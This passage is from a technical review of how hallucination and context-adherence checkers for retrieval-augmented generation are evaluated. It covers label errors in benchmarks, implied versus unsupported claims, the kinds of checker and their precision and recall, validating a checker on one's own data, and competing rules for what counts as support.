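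#### Which way the labels were wrong

Most of the net change in labels was from unsupported to supported. Before the review, each label had about 870 examples. Afterward, the number of unsupported examples had fallen to 693, and the number of supported ones had risen to about 900 even though the researchers had removed ambiguous examples from both groups. In one set of news summaries, the unsupported examples fell from 47 to 21.

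Yu and colleagues found the opposite in RAGTruth, where the main problem was unsupported content that annotators had missed. The collections differ, but the method may also explain part of the contrast. In both studies, people reviewed the labels that differed from a model's. A lenient model will mostly disagree with "unsupported" labels and a strict one with "supported" labels, so which errors reviewers find depends on the model used.

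#### What correction did to the rankings

The corrected labels changed the checkers' ranking. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, ranked second of nine on the original labels and fifth on the corrected ones. Its macro F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but that of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4, and two other large reasoning models also overtook MiniCheck. A developer who relied on the original ranking might have chosen a weaker checker.

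The correction may have favoured large language models, because four of them were used to select the labels for review. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but similar models may make similar judgements. Two of the strongest models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85.3% of the corrected set but only 69.2% of the ambiguous examples, which further suggests that a verdict on an ambiguous example can mean little.

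### Errors inside answers that people accepted

Many collections have only one label for each summary, and those labels are supposed to follow the all-or-nothing rule. *Averaging Bias* tests whether people apply that rule or accept a summary when most of it is sound.

In the test, a judge model rates each sentence as 1 (supported) or 0 (unsupported), and the ratings are combined in two ways. The minimum follows the strict rule, so a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence scores 0. The mean gives partial credit, so the same summary scores 0.67. The researchers then measured how closely each score followed the human labels using correlation, where 1 means that two sets of numbers move together perfectly.

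If people followed the strict rule and the judge made no mistakes, the minimum would match their labels exactly, with a correlation of 1. The mean's correlation would be lower. For three-sentence summaries in which each sentence independently has an 80% chance of being supported, the formula in *Averaging Bias* gives 0.89. If the mean matched the labels as well as the minimum did, or better, that would suggest people were not applying the strict rule.

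Judge errors complicate this because they distort the minimum more. A judge that wrongly rejects 15% of supported sentences will reject at least one sentence in 39% of fully supported three-sentence summaries, reducing the minimum to 0 for those summaries. The test is valid only if the judge's error rate stays below a limit that depends on the collection.

Five open-weight judges rated summaries from four collections. The mean matched the labels better than the minimum did for all five judges on HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, and for three of the five on the other two collections. For the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, the correlation with the labels on HaluEval was 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum, but the gap was only 0.01 or 0.02 on the two collections where the judges were split.

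This evidence about people is weaker than it first appears. HaluEval labeled published summaries as faithful and used ChatGPT to write unfaithful versions. Its summary labels are therefore not human judgments, and the result shows that some of the published summaries contain errors. AggreFact-Other has human labels, but 54% of the sampled sentences were unclear or fragments, which left 28 sentences for estimating the judges' error rates. The weakest judge's estimated error rate ranges from 11% to 45%, and the limit for that collection is about 32%.

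Some of the labels had also been converted in a way that could hide an error. In the FRANK collection, a summary counts as consistent if most annotators found no mistake in it, so the label can miss a real error that only one annotator spotted. The annotators then seem to have averaged, although each of them may have tried to apply the strict rule.

#### Checking the disputed sentences by hand

The manual review is more convincing. From each collection, the researchers reviewed up to 25 summaries that were labeled "faithful" but contained at least one sentence that all five judges called unsupported. They confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unsupported. One of these put Barcelona six points clear, but the article said that the team's manager was six games away from winning the title.

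Some confirmed errors would probably not trouble a reader. Several were leftover web text, such as an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news, which another scheme might exclude because it has no factual content. The review also rejected "Clinton needs to convince voters of her authenticity", attributed to a columnist, because the column discusses Clinton's strengths and challenges without singling out authenticity "in those words". The column could still imply the claim in other words.

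The researchers repeated the exercise within single sentences, using two collections in which people had labelled each sentence. The judges unanimously found an unsupported part in 13.9% of the sentences accepted as supported in one collection and 9.8% in the other. A review of ten of these sentences from each collection confirmed the finding for four in the first and five in the second. If those small samples are typical, about 5% of the accepted sentences contained an unsupported part. According to one sentence, a resolution had passed unanimously, but the transcript recorded only that "the ayes have it", which means that a majority voted in favour.

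An annotator can easily overlook one wrong word in an otherwise accurate sentence, whether or not they are averaging over the claims in an answer. Either way, a "supported" label for a long answer is weak evidence about any particular claim in it.

### When reviewers see a model's objection

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) compared human labels with the judgments of two models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on news summaries from two collections, QAGS-C and SummEval. Each model checked for unsupported content, quoted the first example it found and gave a reason. Two of the researchers then adjudicated cases where the models and the original label did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

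When both models' verdicts differed from the original label, the adjudicators agreed with the models' verdicts in 71% of cases in QAGS-C and 87% in SummEval. But the adjudicators had seen the original label and both models' reasons and quotations before deciding, and they used their own definitions of hallucination. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote decided the case, with the two models' verdicts counted as votes.

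Across the two collections, the adjudicators agreed with the models more often when the models found an error than when they cleared a summary. They agreed in 43 of the 44 cases where both models found an error that the original label had missed, but in 27 of the 40 where both models cleared a summary that the original annotators had rejected. When Gemini alone found an error, against both GPT-5 Mini and the original label, the adjudicators agreed with it in 26 of 31 cases.

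A quoted error is easy to verify, so people who missed "six points" at first may see the problem once someone points to it. But a confidently stated reason may also persuade a reader to reject a fair inference. The study can't separate these two explanations because no group of adjudicators decided without seeing the models' reasons. Giving some reviewers false objections would also have shown how easily a plausible argument swayed them.

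The adjudicators didn't re-examine summaries where both models agreed with the original label. After replacing the disputed labels, Atasoy and colleagues reported that Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%. The second figure is correct only if every unanimous verdict was right, so it is probably too high.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) also examined SummEval, comparing models' ratings with those of crowd workers. When the two differed, the models were usually closer to an expert's rating, and their advantage grew with their confidence. This supports using models' confident disagreements with crowd workers to decide which labels to recheck. It doesn't show that a model should overrule an expert, since the expert's rating was the standard for both.

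### What a human label can settle

A label is most useful when another person can check the reason for it. If a reviewer marks "six points" as an error and quotes the sentence about six games, a second reader can confirm the error in seconds. Claims about names, numbers and negations can usually be checked this way. A label that says only "unsupported" is harder to confirm, because the second reader has to search the whole context for evidence the reviewer might have missed.

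The reverse is true for a complete answer, because one confirmed error shows that the answer is not fully supported, while a "supported" label is right only if every claim is supported. Annotators should therefore label each claim separately and let software combine the labels.

Annotators can establish that the date in the Booker Prize summary is correct and that it is missing from the article. Whether the summary may use it depends on what the application is for, so adding more annotators would not settle the question. If the labels record the missing fact, as RAGTruth's extra labels partly do, a developer can later change the rule on outside facts without having anyone reread the answers.

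A second reviewer should also judge whether the context supports a statement before seeing a model's objection, then read the objection and judge again. Recording both judgments shows how often the objection pointed out a real oversight and how often it changed the reviewer's mind on a debatable point.

Errors and ambiguity in human labels also limit how precisely anyone can compare checkers. Of the 1,749 examples that Seo and colleagues collected, 6.7% were labeled wrongly and another 9.1% were ambiguous. A perfect checker that matched the original labels on half of the ambiguous examples would therefore appear only about 89% accurate. A checker that scored 92% would have to reproduce some of the annotators' mistakes, or match their choices on more than half of the ambiguous examples, which have no single right answer.

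## How well do automatic checkers tell implied from unsupported?

Automatic checkers do best when the context states a claim outright. It is less clear how well they handle implied claims, because most tests group stated and implied claims together as "supported". Researchers have better evidence that checkers often accept true claims that the context doesn't contain.

### How the main kinds of checker work

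**Inference classifiers** are fairly small models trained for natural language inference. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a typical setup. A language model splits the answer into claims, and the software finds the context passage most similar to each claim. The classifier then estimates the probability that the passage entails the claim. The answer's hallucination score is 1 minus the average of those probabilities, so three claims with probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.35 give a score of 0.24.

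This design handles implied claims poorly, because a conclusion that rests on three separate sentences will get a low probability if the classifier sees only one of them. The training data also matters, since older classifiers missed about half of the implied entailments in Havaldar and colleagues' test.

**Small verification models** learn to check claims from examples that each contain a document, a claim and a verdict. Larger models generate much of this training data. MiniCheck returns only a verdict, while Lynx, a version of Meta's Llama 3, can reason about the question, the retrieved passages and the answer before passing or failing the answer.

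In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to give verdicts and explain them. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 label and explain 52,000 existing examples, then discarded those where its verdict differed from the original label. They also removed explanations that didn't help another model reach the right verdict, and examples that added little variety, which left about 28,000. In a second round of training, they rewarded FaithLens for each correct verdict and, separately, for each explanation that led a weaker model to the correct verdict.

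If DeepSeek wrongly rejects a valid inference, the first filter removes that example from the training data, so the new model trains on fewer of the kinds of claims DeepSeek gets wrong. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter checker trained with a similar filter, which kept only examples where GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human label. The two differed on about 21% of the available examples.

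**Prompted judges** follow written instructions, so a developer can change the rule by editing the prompt, without any training. Ding and colleagues' prompt defines their classes and instructs the judge to break the sentence into separate facts and choose a class. In 2026, several companies also released "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of text.

**Detectors that read internal signals** measure a model's internal activity as it processes the answer. ReDeEP, for example, compares activity in the parts that copy from the context with activity in the parts that supply knowledge from training. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) notes that such methods need access to the model's internals, which many commercial services don't provide.

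Many of these detectors treat a model's uncertainty as a warning sign. That helps catch guesses, but a model can be certain that Harlow is in Essex even when the library page doesn't say so. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes the related objection that a detector relying on a model's training knowledge has the same gaps and outdated information as that knowledge.

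### What precision, recall and balanced accuracy measure

Ding and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of these families by running them on their labelled summary sentences. For the main comparison, they excluded sentences that were ambiguous, depended on outside knowledge or had no factual content, leaving about 1,500 supported and 300 unsupported sentences.

Their best checker was GPT-5 with extra evidence from the web. Working back from the published percentages, it flagged about 288 sentences, of which 216 were unsupported and 72 were false alarms. Three measures describe this result:

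- **Recall** is the share of unsupported sentences that the checker found: 216 ÷ 300, or 72%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged sentences that really were unsupported: 216 ÷ 288, or 75%.
- **Balanced accuracy** averages that recall with the share of supported sentences accepted, here 1,428 ÷ 1,500, or 95.2%. The result is 83.6%.

Some papers instead calculate recall for supported claims, where a high figure means few false alarms. Recall figures from two papers can be compared directly only if both use the same convention.

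| Checker | Kind | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with outside evidence | Judge | 72.0% | 75.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5 | Judge | 71.0% | 69.8% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Judge | 64.7% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Judge | 21.3% | 90.1% | 60.4% |
| Lynx 70B | Small verification model | 38.7% | 54.2% | 66.1% |
| MiniCheck 7B | Small verification model | 25.7% | 55.4% | 60.8% |
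| ReDeEP | Internal signals | 66.7% | 20.1% | 57.1% |
| InFusE | Inference classifier | 38.0% | 14.4% | 46.8% |

(Lynx 70B is small only by comparison with the largest judges.)

MiniCheck raised about 62 false alarms, slightly fewer than the best checker, but found only 77 of the 300 unsupported sentences. ReDeEP found about 200, but it also flagged roughly half of the supported sentences, which would make it useless for choosing which sentences to review. InFusE did worse than guessing.

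The comparison favours GPT-5 in two ways. It was one of the five models whose disagreements sent labels back to the annotators, so the annotators could reconsider some labels that conflicted with its judgments. Its outside evidence also came from web pages that the annotators had saved while labelling the same sentences, and an ordinary application would not have such a collection. ReDeEP was at a disadvantage because it used the internal signals of Llama 2 7B while that model processed summaries it had not written.

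#### What the comparison leaves out

Ding and colleagues merged stated and implied sentences for this table, so it doesn't show how many of the implied ones each checker rejected. Their data contains about 265 implied sentences. The best checker could have rejected anywhere from none of these to 27% of them, depending on how many of its 72 false alarms fell on them, and its balanced accuracy would still be 83.6%.

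Ding and colleagues did test whether judges could name the exact class, this time including the sentences set aside earlier. All the judges failed to recognise most of the ambiguous sentences and most of those that depended on outside knowledge, usually classing the latter as supported. They suggest that the models fail to detect when they are drawing on their own knowledge. For example, a judge that learned in training what a green jacket means in golf may treat the Masters claim as if the article had made it.

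Giving GPT-5 the relevant web pages made its "outside knowledge" labels more precise, but it didn't find more of the sentences that belonged under that label. This makes sense if GPT-5 struggles to notice that a fact is missing from the document, since a web page confirming the fact doesn't help with that.

### Accepting only what the context states

A judge that sorts sentences into classes is still useful if a developer acts on only the safest class. Ding and colleagues tested trusting a sentence only when the judge called it explicitly supported. With GPT-5 and outside evidence, over 60% of sentences got that label, and under 4% of those were hallucinated. At those rates, a developer with 1,000 sentences could accept a little over 600 automatically, expect about two dozen errors among them, and have people check the rest.

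The policy doesn't require the judge to be good at inference, because it sends implied claims to a reviewer along with the fabricated ones. This takes time but prevents a false alarm from deleting a sound conclusion. However, Ding and colleagues' unfaithful class contains only fabricated and contradicting sentences, so someone who also counts outside knowledge as an error could find more than 4% wrong.

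In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe their company's checker, which runs every claim through two decision models and uses a slower general model unless both are highly confident that the context supports the claim. The two models settled 20% of 29,320 claims without the general model, and 98.7% of those verdicts matched the human labels. With this stricter condition, the error rate was lower than in Ding and colleagues' test, but far fewer claims qualified. The two tests used different data, so they don't show which system is better.

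### Making judges argue both sides

A single judge often settles on one reading of a sentence without considering others. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* describes an attempt to prevent this by making judges debate. Four copies of Llama 3 70B receive a document and its summary. The software tells two of them that they believe the summary is faithful and the other two that they believe it is unfaithful, regardless of what they would have concluded themselves. They argue for up to three rounds and stop early if they agree. If they still disagree after the last round, further copies of the model read the arguments and vote.

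On summaries of council meetings, balanced accuracy rose from 68.2% with one judge to 75.1% with the debate. A debate without assigned positions reached only 69.1%, so most of the gain came from assigning half of the judges to look for errors. Running three debates and combining the votes raised accuracy to about 78%. The debates also produced more false alarms, probably because two judges were told to find errors.

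The researchers then asked whether some disagreements had a right answer at all. They had professional linguists examine 770 summary sentences for ambiguity. Two experts settled the final labels, and 131 sentences (17%) counted as ambiguous. The researchers grouped them by cause:

- 34% had problems of context, such as a correct statement moved into a different setting.
- 29% involved implicit reasoning that a reader couldn't trace directly to the document.
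- 29% had more than one possible meaning.
- 7% had other causes.

One example of ambiguous meaning is a sentence about "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit", which may or may not mean that he commented on Brexit. The example of implicit reasoning is less convincing. An article reported that a boy's parents rescued him from a pit, and the summary said they "jumped in". They could have used a rope or reached down, so the detail is fabricated under Ding and colleagues' definitions. The 29% therefore probably includes some additions that a stricter scheme would reject.

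#### Finding the ambiguous sentences automatically

The researchers compared four ways to detect ambiguity with Llama 3 70B.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ask one judge 41 times and look for a nearly even split | 52.0% |
| Give one judge the list of ambiguity types | 59.3% |
| Look for debates in which no judge changed position | 66.1% |
| Give a judge the debate arguments and the list of types | 71.4% |

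The first result matters for anyone using ChainPoll, which also involves asking a judge the same question several times, because a split vote gives almost no information about whether the sentence is ambiguous. The best method checks for sound arguments on both sides instead of counting votes.

Even 71.4% would make the method awkward to use. If it recognised ambiguous and clear sentences equally well, it would find about 94 of the 131 ambiguous ones but also flag about 183 of the 639 clear ones, so about two out of three warnings would be wrong.

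### What newer judges can do

*GRACE* is the closest test of this section's question. It separates two kinds of error in models' written reasoning. Its grounding questions test whether facts come from the supplied passages, and its inference questions test whether conclusions follow from a passage. Judges had to find the unfaithful steps. The table shows F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the two datasets in each group.

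| Judge | Grounding F1 | Inference F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.8 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 37.3 |

The two large judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, are close on grounding, but Gemini is clearly ahead on inference. The two smaller judges are much worse at inference than at grounding. Part of that gap may arise because unfaithful steps were less common in the inference questions, which tends to lower F1. But that can't explain why Gemini scored higher on inference than on grounding while GPT-5.4 scored lower. A developer who chose between these two by how well they spot invented facts would pick GPT-5.4, which is weaker at judging conclusions.

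The test set is difficult by design because it consists of reasoning steps on which earlier judges had disagreed, so scores on ordinary answers should be higher.

The judges' prompts listed common kinds of error, such as reversing a cause or drawing a conclusion stronger than the premises allow. Without the list, Gemma 4 31B's average F1 fell from 77.5 to 68.8. The list helped Gemma and another model, Qwen3.5 27B, more with inference (9 to 10 points) than with grounding (3 to 7 points). Most teams could add a similar list to their own prompts with little effort.

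#### When an apparent false alarm is a real error

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as judges by planting errors. They had a model change one important fact wherever it appeared in the passages supporting a question. For example, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became 35%. The same three models answered the questions from the altered passages, then each judged all three models' answers against the original passages, without seeing what had changed. A model was about as likely as the other two to catch a planted error in its own answer. Recall ranged from 78% to 91% and precision from 78% to 94%, depending on the judge and the answering model.

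For the precision score, a warning was correct only if the answer had repeated the planted error. Selvam and Ghosh reviewed 25 apparent false alarms by hand and confirmed none of them. In 22 cases the judge had found a different error, two came from mistakes in the automatic labels, and one was unclear. For example, one answer avoided the planted error but attributed a change in lease accounting to recent action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The passages credited the rule to another body and didn't connect it with the SEC.

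The judges may still raise false alarms. The review found none in 25 cases, but the true rate among such warnings could still be about 12%. One person did the review, using a strict standard, and the sample over-represented unusual answers. Most of the apparent false alarms came from answers that refused the question or reported conflicting evidence, not from ordinary answers containing valid inferences. The result is a good reason to read a checker's objections before counting them as mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often these judges reject implied claims.

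### When reasoning lowers recall

Implied claims require reasoning to check, and checkers are more accurate on average when they reason before deciding. But Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found that reasoning first can make a checker less useful to teams that can tolerate very few false alarms.

In a test on answers to questions about supplied documents, Lynx 8B with reasoning caught 82.9% of the hallucinated answers but also flagged 17.3% of the sound ones. The usual remedy is to raise the threshold, so that the checker flags an answer only when it is more confident. The share of hallucinated answers caught fell to 35.4% when the threshold was set to flag at most 1% of sound answers, and to 60.5% when the limit was 5%.

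When the same models gave a verdict without reasoning, their overall accuracy was lower, but their recall at the 1% limit was usually higher. To find out why, Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at each step and measured how likely the model was to flag the answer. In cases that ended as false alarms, this probability rose steadily as the model reasoned. By the end, the model's confidence was nearly as high for wrong verdicts as for right ones, so no threshold could separate them.

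The effect varies with the material. On questions about Covid-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had 70.6% recall at the 1% limit with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the two confidence scores gave 79.2%, better than either. (The paper's most striking contrast, 13.8% recall with reasoning against 40.0% without, comes from detecting unsafe text, not hallucinations.)

More reasoning doesn't necessarily help newer models either. *RefVerifier* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra checked 100 scientific citations with 72% accuracy at low reasoning effort, 73% at medium and 72% at high.

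### Which older figures are out of date

Small checkers have improved since MiniCheck 7B, which had a recall of 26%. Si and colleagues report a macro F1 of 86.4 for FaithLens across 12 datasets, compared with 80.7 for MiniCheck and 86.1 for GPT-5.2. Running FaithLens on 1,200 examples cost about $0.10, compared with about $15 for GPT-5.2. Si and colleagues used Seo and colleagues' cleaned version of the data, which leaves out the ambiguous examples, so the scores apply to claims with a fairly clear answer. FaithLens labels claims only as "faithful" or "hallucinated", so it can't identify a claim as implied.

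In November 2026, the best systems reached a balanced accuracy of about 79.5% on the uncleaned version of 11 of those datasets. Hobbs and Hinson report that two commercial decision models, each used alone, accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones, so missed errors were still the larger problem.

No one seems to have repeated Ding and colleagues' comparison with 2026 models. Later judges may well beat both GPT-5's 72% recall and the 71.4% for detecting ambiguity, which comes from a model two years out of date, but there are no newer figures for either. The newer tests also don't measure whether judges have become better at noticing outside knowledge, because they use only two labels or classify errors in another way.

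### Validating a checker on your own data

Because of these gaps, developers can't determine from a published score how a checker will treat implied claims in a particular application. They can learn this by testing the checker on the application's own answers, as long as they report the results for each class separately.

Suppose a developer labels 100 claims in each of five classes and runs a checker on them. The results in this table are invented.

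| Class | Accepted by the checker | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | 98 | 2 |
| Implicitly supported | 60 | 40 |
| Dependent on outside knowledge | 75 | 25 |
| Fabricated | 30 | 70 |
| Contradicting | 10 | 90 |

If each class were as common as it is in Ding and colleagues' data, this checker would accept 91% of supported sentences and catch 74% of fabricated or contradicting ones. Its balanced accuracy would be about 83%, almost the same as GPT-5's. But it rejects two out of five valid inferences and accepts three out of four additions from outside knowledge.

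#### Choosing the claims

A random sample will contain too few implied claims to estimate the checker's false alarm rate on them precisely. In Ding and colleagues' data, implied claims made up 13% of sentences, so 200 random claims would include about 26. If the checker rejected 5 out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 39%. If it rejected 20 out of 100, the range would narrow to 13% to 29%. It is better to keep collecting until each class has about 100 claims, then weight the results by how common each class is in real answers.

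The sample should include claims that the checker accepted as well as those it rejected, because missed errors appear only among the accepted ones.

#### Testing the inference itself

A checker may accept an implied claim because it sounds plausible. Selvam and Ghosh's method of altering the passages can expose this. The library page implies that the café shuts at 5 pm on weekdays, because the library closes at 6 pm and the café an hour earlier. Changing "an hour" to "two hours" makes the claim false, and deleting the library's closing time leaves it unsupported. A checker that accepts the claim for all three versions of the page isn't basing its verdict on the inference.

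A developer can test for outside knowledge the same way, by adding the sentence "Harlow is in Essex" to the page and seeing whether the verdict changes. A checker that accepts the claim both with and without the sentence is filling the gap from its training, or has a rule that allows it to.

#### Writing down the rule

The judge's prompt should state which classes count as support, because its wording can change the error rate considerably. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, assess 900 general knowledge answers that people had labelled for factual correctness. When the prompt asked whether a short reference answer supported everything in the response, the judges tended to reject true details missing from the reference. Asking about factual correctness instead brought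 the verdicts closer to the human labels for most combinations of judge and answering model.

To measure context adherence, the judge needs to be asked whether the context supports the answer. If asked whether the answer is "correct" or "accurate", the judge may accept any true fact, even one missing from the context.

#### Scoring ambiguous claims

How ambiguous claims are scored can change the result more than the choice of checker. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) compares a clinician's judgements with labels from a panel of models. Agreement was 81.3% when each ambiguous case counted as half an agreement, and 96.9% when it counted as a full one. The difference implies that about 31% of the cases were ambiguous. A developer should report how many claims were ambiguous and give the score with and without them.

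#### Setting the threshold and running the test

The developer should choose the prompt, the threshold and the model on one part of the data, then run the final test once on the rest. Hobbs and Hinson fixed their system and its stopping rules before they checked the first test claim. Even after thousands of claims, their running score still moved between 79.0% and 79.9%, so a small team shouldn't give much weight to a difference of a point or two.

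If false alarms are a serious problem, the test should measure recall at the false-alarm rate the team can accept, with and without reasoning. The team should calculate that rate separately for implied claims, because a checker that wrongly rejects 5% of all supported claims could still reject more than a quarter of the implied ones if its mistakes are concentrated there.

Someone should read every disagreement between the checker and the labels and record whether it was a false alarm, a real error the label missed, a mistake in the label, or an unclear case. The developer can then correct the labels and reuse the set when the judge model or the prompt changes.

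## Should implied statements and common knowledge count as adherent?

The library answer scored from 0.25 to 0.75, depending on what counted as support. No experiment can show which score is right, because that depends on what readers need from the answer. Developers usually choose something close to one of three rules.

| Kind of claim | Strict rule | Entailment rule | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
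| Stated in the context, or trivially entailed by it | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Deduced from the context by a real step of reasoning | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Harmless common knowledge | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Other outside facts | Reject | Reject | Usually reject |
| Fabricated or contradicting | Reject | Reject | Reject |

### The strict rule

Facts that a model learned in training can be wrong or out of date. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested assistants that answer questions about UK immigration, studying abroad and software from short reference notes. Mohammadi points out that in immigration or admissions advice, a confident figure from the model's own knowledge may be old or wrong for the person asking. The reader also can't tell which sentences came from the notes.

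This is an argument against outside facts, though, which the entailment rule also excludes. Compared with that rule, the strict rule makes statements easier to trace. *From Norms to Indicators (N2I-RAG)* (2026) describes a legal RAG system that flags a statement as unreliable if it doesn't link to a retrieved passage. A lawyer can then verify a statement by reading the passage, without repeating a chain of reasoning. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), users of knowledge-intensive applications often value verifiable answers over merely correct ones.

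However, a strict checker penalises good answers. Mohammadi ran RAGAS, the claim-ratio tool, on 20 answers, and it scored every one below 1, including five that Mohammadi considered clean. It counted arithmetic on supplied figures, advice and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Tuning an assistant to raise that score would make it less likely to do arithmetic or say when it lacks information.

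### The entailment rule

A valid deduction can't be false if the context is true, so it adds no risk of error. If a checker rejects valid deductions, you can no longer tell from a low score whether the model added anything the context doesn't support.

*Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) states this rule most clearly. Its judge accepts paraphrases and direct inferences, but an inference must be "strictly logical" and use only the text provided. The judge counts claims supported only by outside knowledge as hallucinated.

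If a statement had to follow logically from the context to count as adherent, little could be said when the context contains only clues. A history of saving several recipes every week doesn't entail that a user enjoys cooking, but few people would call that conclusion an invention. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026), which concerns what an AI agent should remember about its user, therefore has its judge accept conclusions supported by several independent signals, but not those that are merely plausible or rest on a single weak signal. The judge also requires stronger evidence for a value than for an interest. For example, years of vegetarian orders would support the conclusion that a user likes vegetarian food, but not that they morally object to eating meat.

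That standard makes sense for remembering preferences. Applied to a contract, it would let through conclusions that the contract's author could deny.

### The permissive rule

Ordinary writing is full of unsourced facts. An article may mention Lyon without saying that it is in France, but a summary for young children would be better with that detail. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *FaithBench* that users often value what a model adds through reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. Answers without any such additions can read stiffly or confuse newcomers.

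Many of these additions are also true. Valjakka and colleagues found that a judge checking for support called 52.9% of answers hallucinated even though people had judged them factually correct. The rate fell to 23.2% once the researchers removed the elaboration. They accept, however, that support may be the right target when an answer is meant to come from documents.

The main problem is that common knowledge has no agreed boundary, so the judge has to use its own training to decide what counts. If it learned the same outdated fact as the model it is checking, it will mark the error as adherent.

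Even a permissive rule shouldn't let common knowledge override the documents. If a passage states that water has a smell, Bao and colleagues count the true claim that water is odourless as a hallucination.

### What published judges accept

All three rules appear in papers from 2026, usually under the name of faithfulness or groundedness. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) forbids its judge from using outside knowledge, to avoid overestimating how well the system's answers are grounded. Sutradhar and colleagues tell their judge to mark common knowledge as supported. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) counts "specifics absent from the source" as hallucination, but its prompt gives no guidance on deductions or common knowledge.

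| Source | Inference from the context | Outside knowledge | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Norms to Indicators (N2I-RAG)* | Each statement needs a link to a passage | No | Strict |
| *Averaging Bias* | Only if trivial | No | Strict |
| *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | Evidence must "directly" support the claim | No | Strict |
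| *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* | Yes, if strictly logical | No | Entailment |
| *GRACE* | Yes, if logically derivable | No | Entailment |
| Tang and colleagues | Yes, including reasonable inferences that combine several statements | No | Entailment |
| *When to Remember, When to Abstain* | Yes, from converging evidence | Not mentioned | Looser than entailment |
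| Sutradhar and colleagues | Not mentioned | Common knowledge | Permissive |
| *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* | Not mentioned | Anything with a verifiable external reference | Permissive |
| *FlashAttention with Statistics* | Not mentioned | Added specifics rejected | Unclear |

The word "directly" in a prompt doesn't reliably indicate which rule a judge will apply. Tang and colleagues require direct support in one line of their prompt, then accept reasonable inferences in another. A judge given only the line requiring direct support might reject the café's closing time.

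A set of rules can also be lenient about common knowledge but stricter about implied statements, so the rules can't always be ranked from strict to lenient. Sutradhar and colleagues give full credit for common knowledge but half a point when the evidence is related to a claim without fully confirming it. Their judge could therefore give full credit for "Lyon is in France" and half for a deduction from two emails. Two faithfulness scores are comparable only if the judges had similar instructions.

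### FaithBench's "benign" and "questionable" labels

Bao and colleagues gave the disputed cases their own labels instead of choosing one rule. An "unwanted" hallucination either contradicts the source passage or is supported by neither the passage nor fact. A "benign" one is clearly a hallucination, but a reader would accept or even welcome it. "Questionable" covers cases where people would disagree about whether there is a hallucination.

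Most of the 11 annotators specialized in detecting hallucinations. Their chance-corrected agreement was fairly good, at 0.75, when the choice was between a consistent summary and an unwanted hallucination. Grouping benign cases with the consistent ones lowered this to 0.68, and adding "questionable" as a third option lowered it to 0.58. Before the annotators discussed their differences, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

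Ding and colleagues call the two definitions subjective and hard to apply consistently, and they link several labelling errors to them. Whether content is "benign" depends on what a reader would welcome, which may differ between a doctor and a patient. The label covers both logic and world knowledge, so it could apply to both the café's closing time and the claim about Essex, although only the first passes the entailment rule. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later described benign content as supported by world knowledge but absent from the article, and did not mention logical reasoning.

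The "Questionable" label shows that people may disagree about a sentence but not why, so a sentence that one annotator misread can get the same label as one that is truly vague. Bao and colleagues acknowledge the low agreement on both labels and call for a better scheme.

### The "supplementary" label

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* uses the label "supplementary" in TRIVIA+, a benchmark whose four sentence labels closely follow those of FACTS Grounding. The label is for text that doesn't bear on the question, such as "The answer is based on my understanding of the article", rather than for harmless extra facts. Annotators choose it only when "supported", "contradicted" and "not mentioned" don't apply. The accompanying judge prompt accepts supplementary text only if it makes no specific factual claim.

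Because these sentences count as faithful, they raise a claim ratio. If the greeting and farewell in the library answer counted as supported, a score of 4/8 would become 6/10.

TRIVIA+ has a separate instruction for common knowledge. Annotators may accept numbers they can calculate and conclusions they can infer from the article. They may look up general terms and concepts, but not facts about particular people, dates or events. In one example, an article quotes Docter on the prospects for *Toy Story 5*, and the answer calls him the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar. The article doesn't give his title, so the correct label is "not mentioned".

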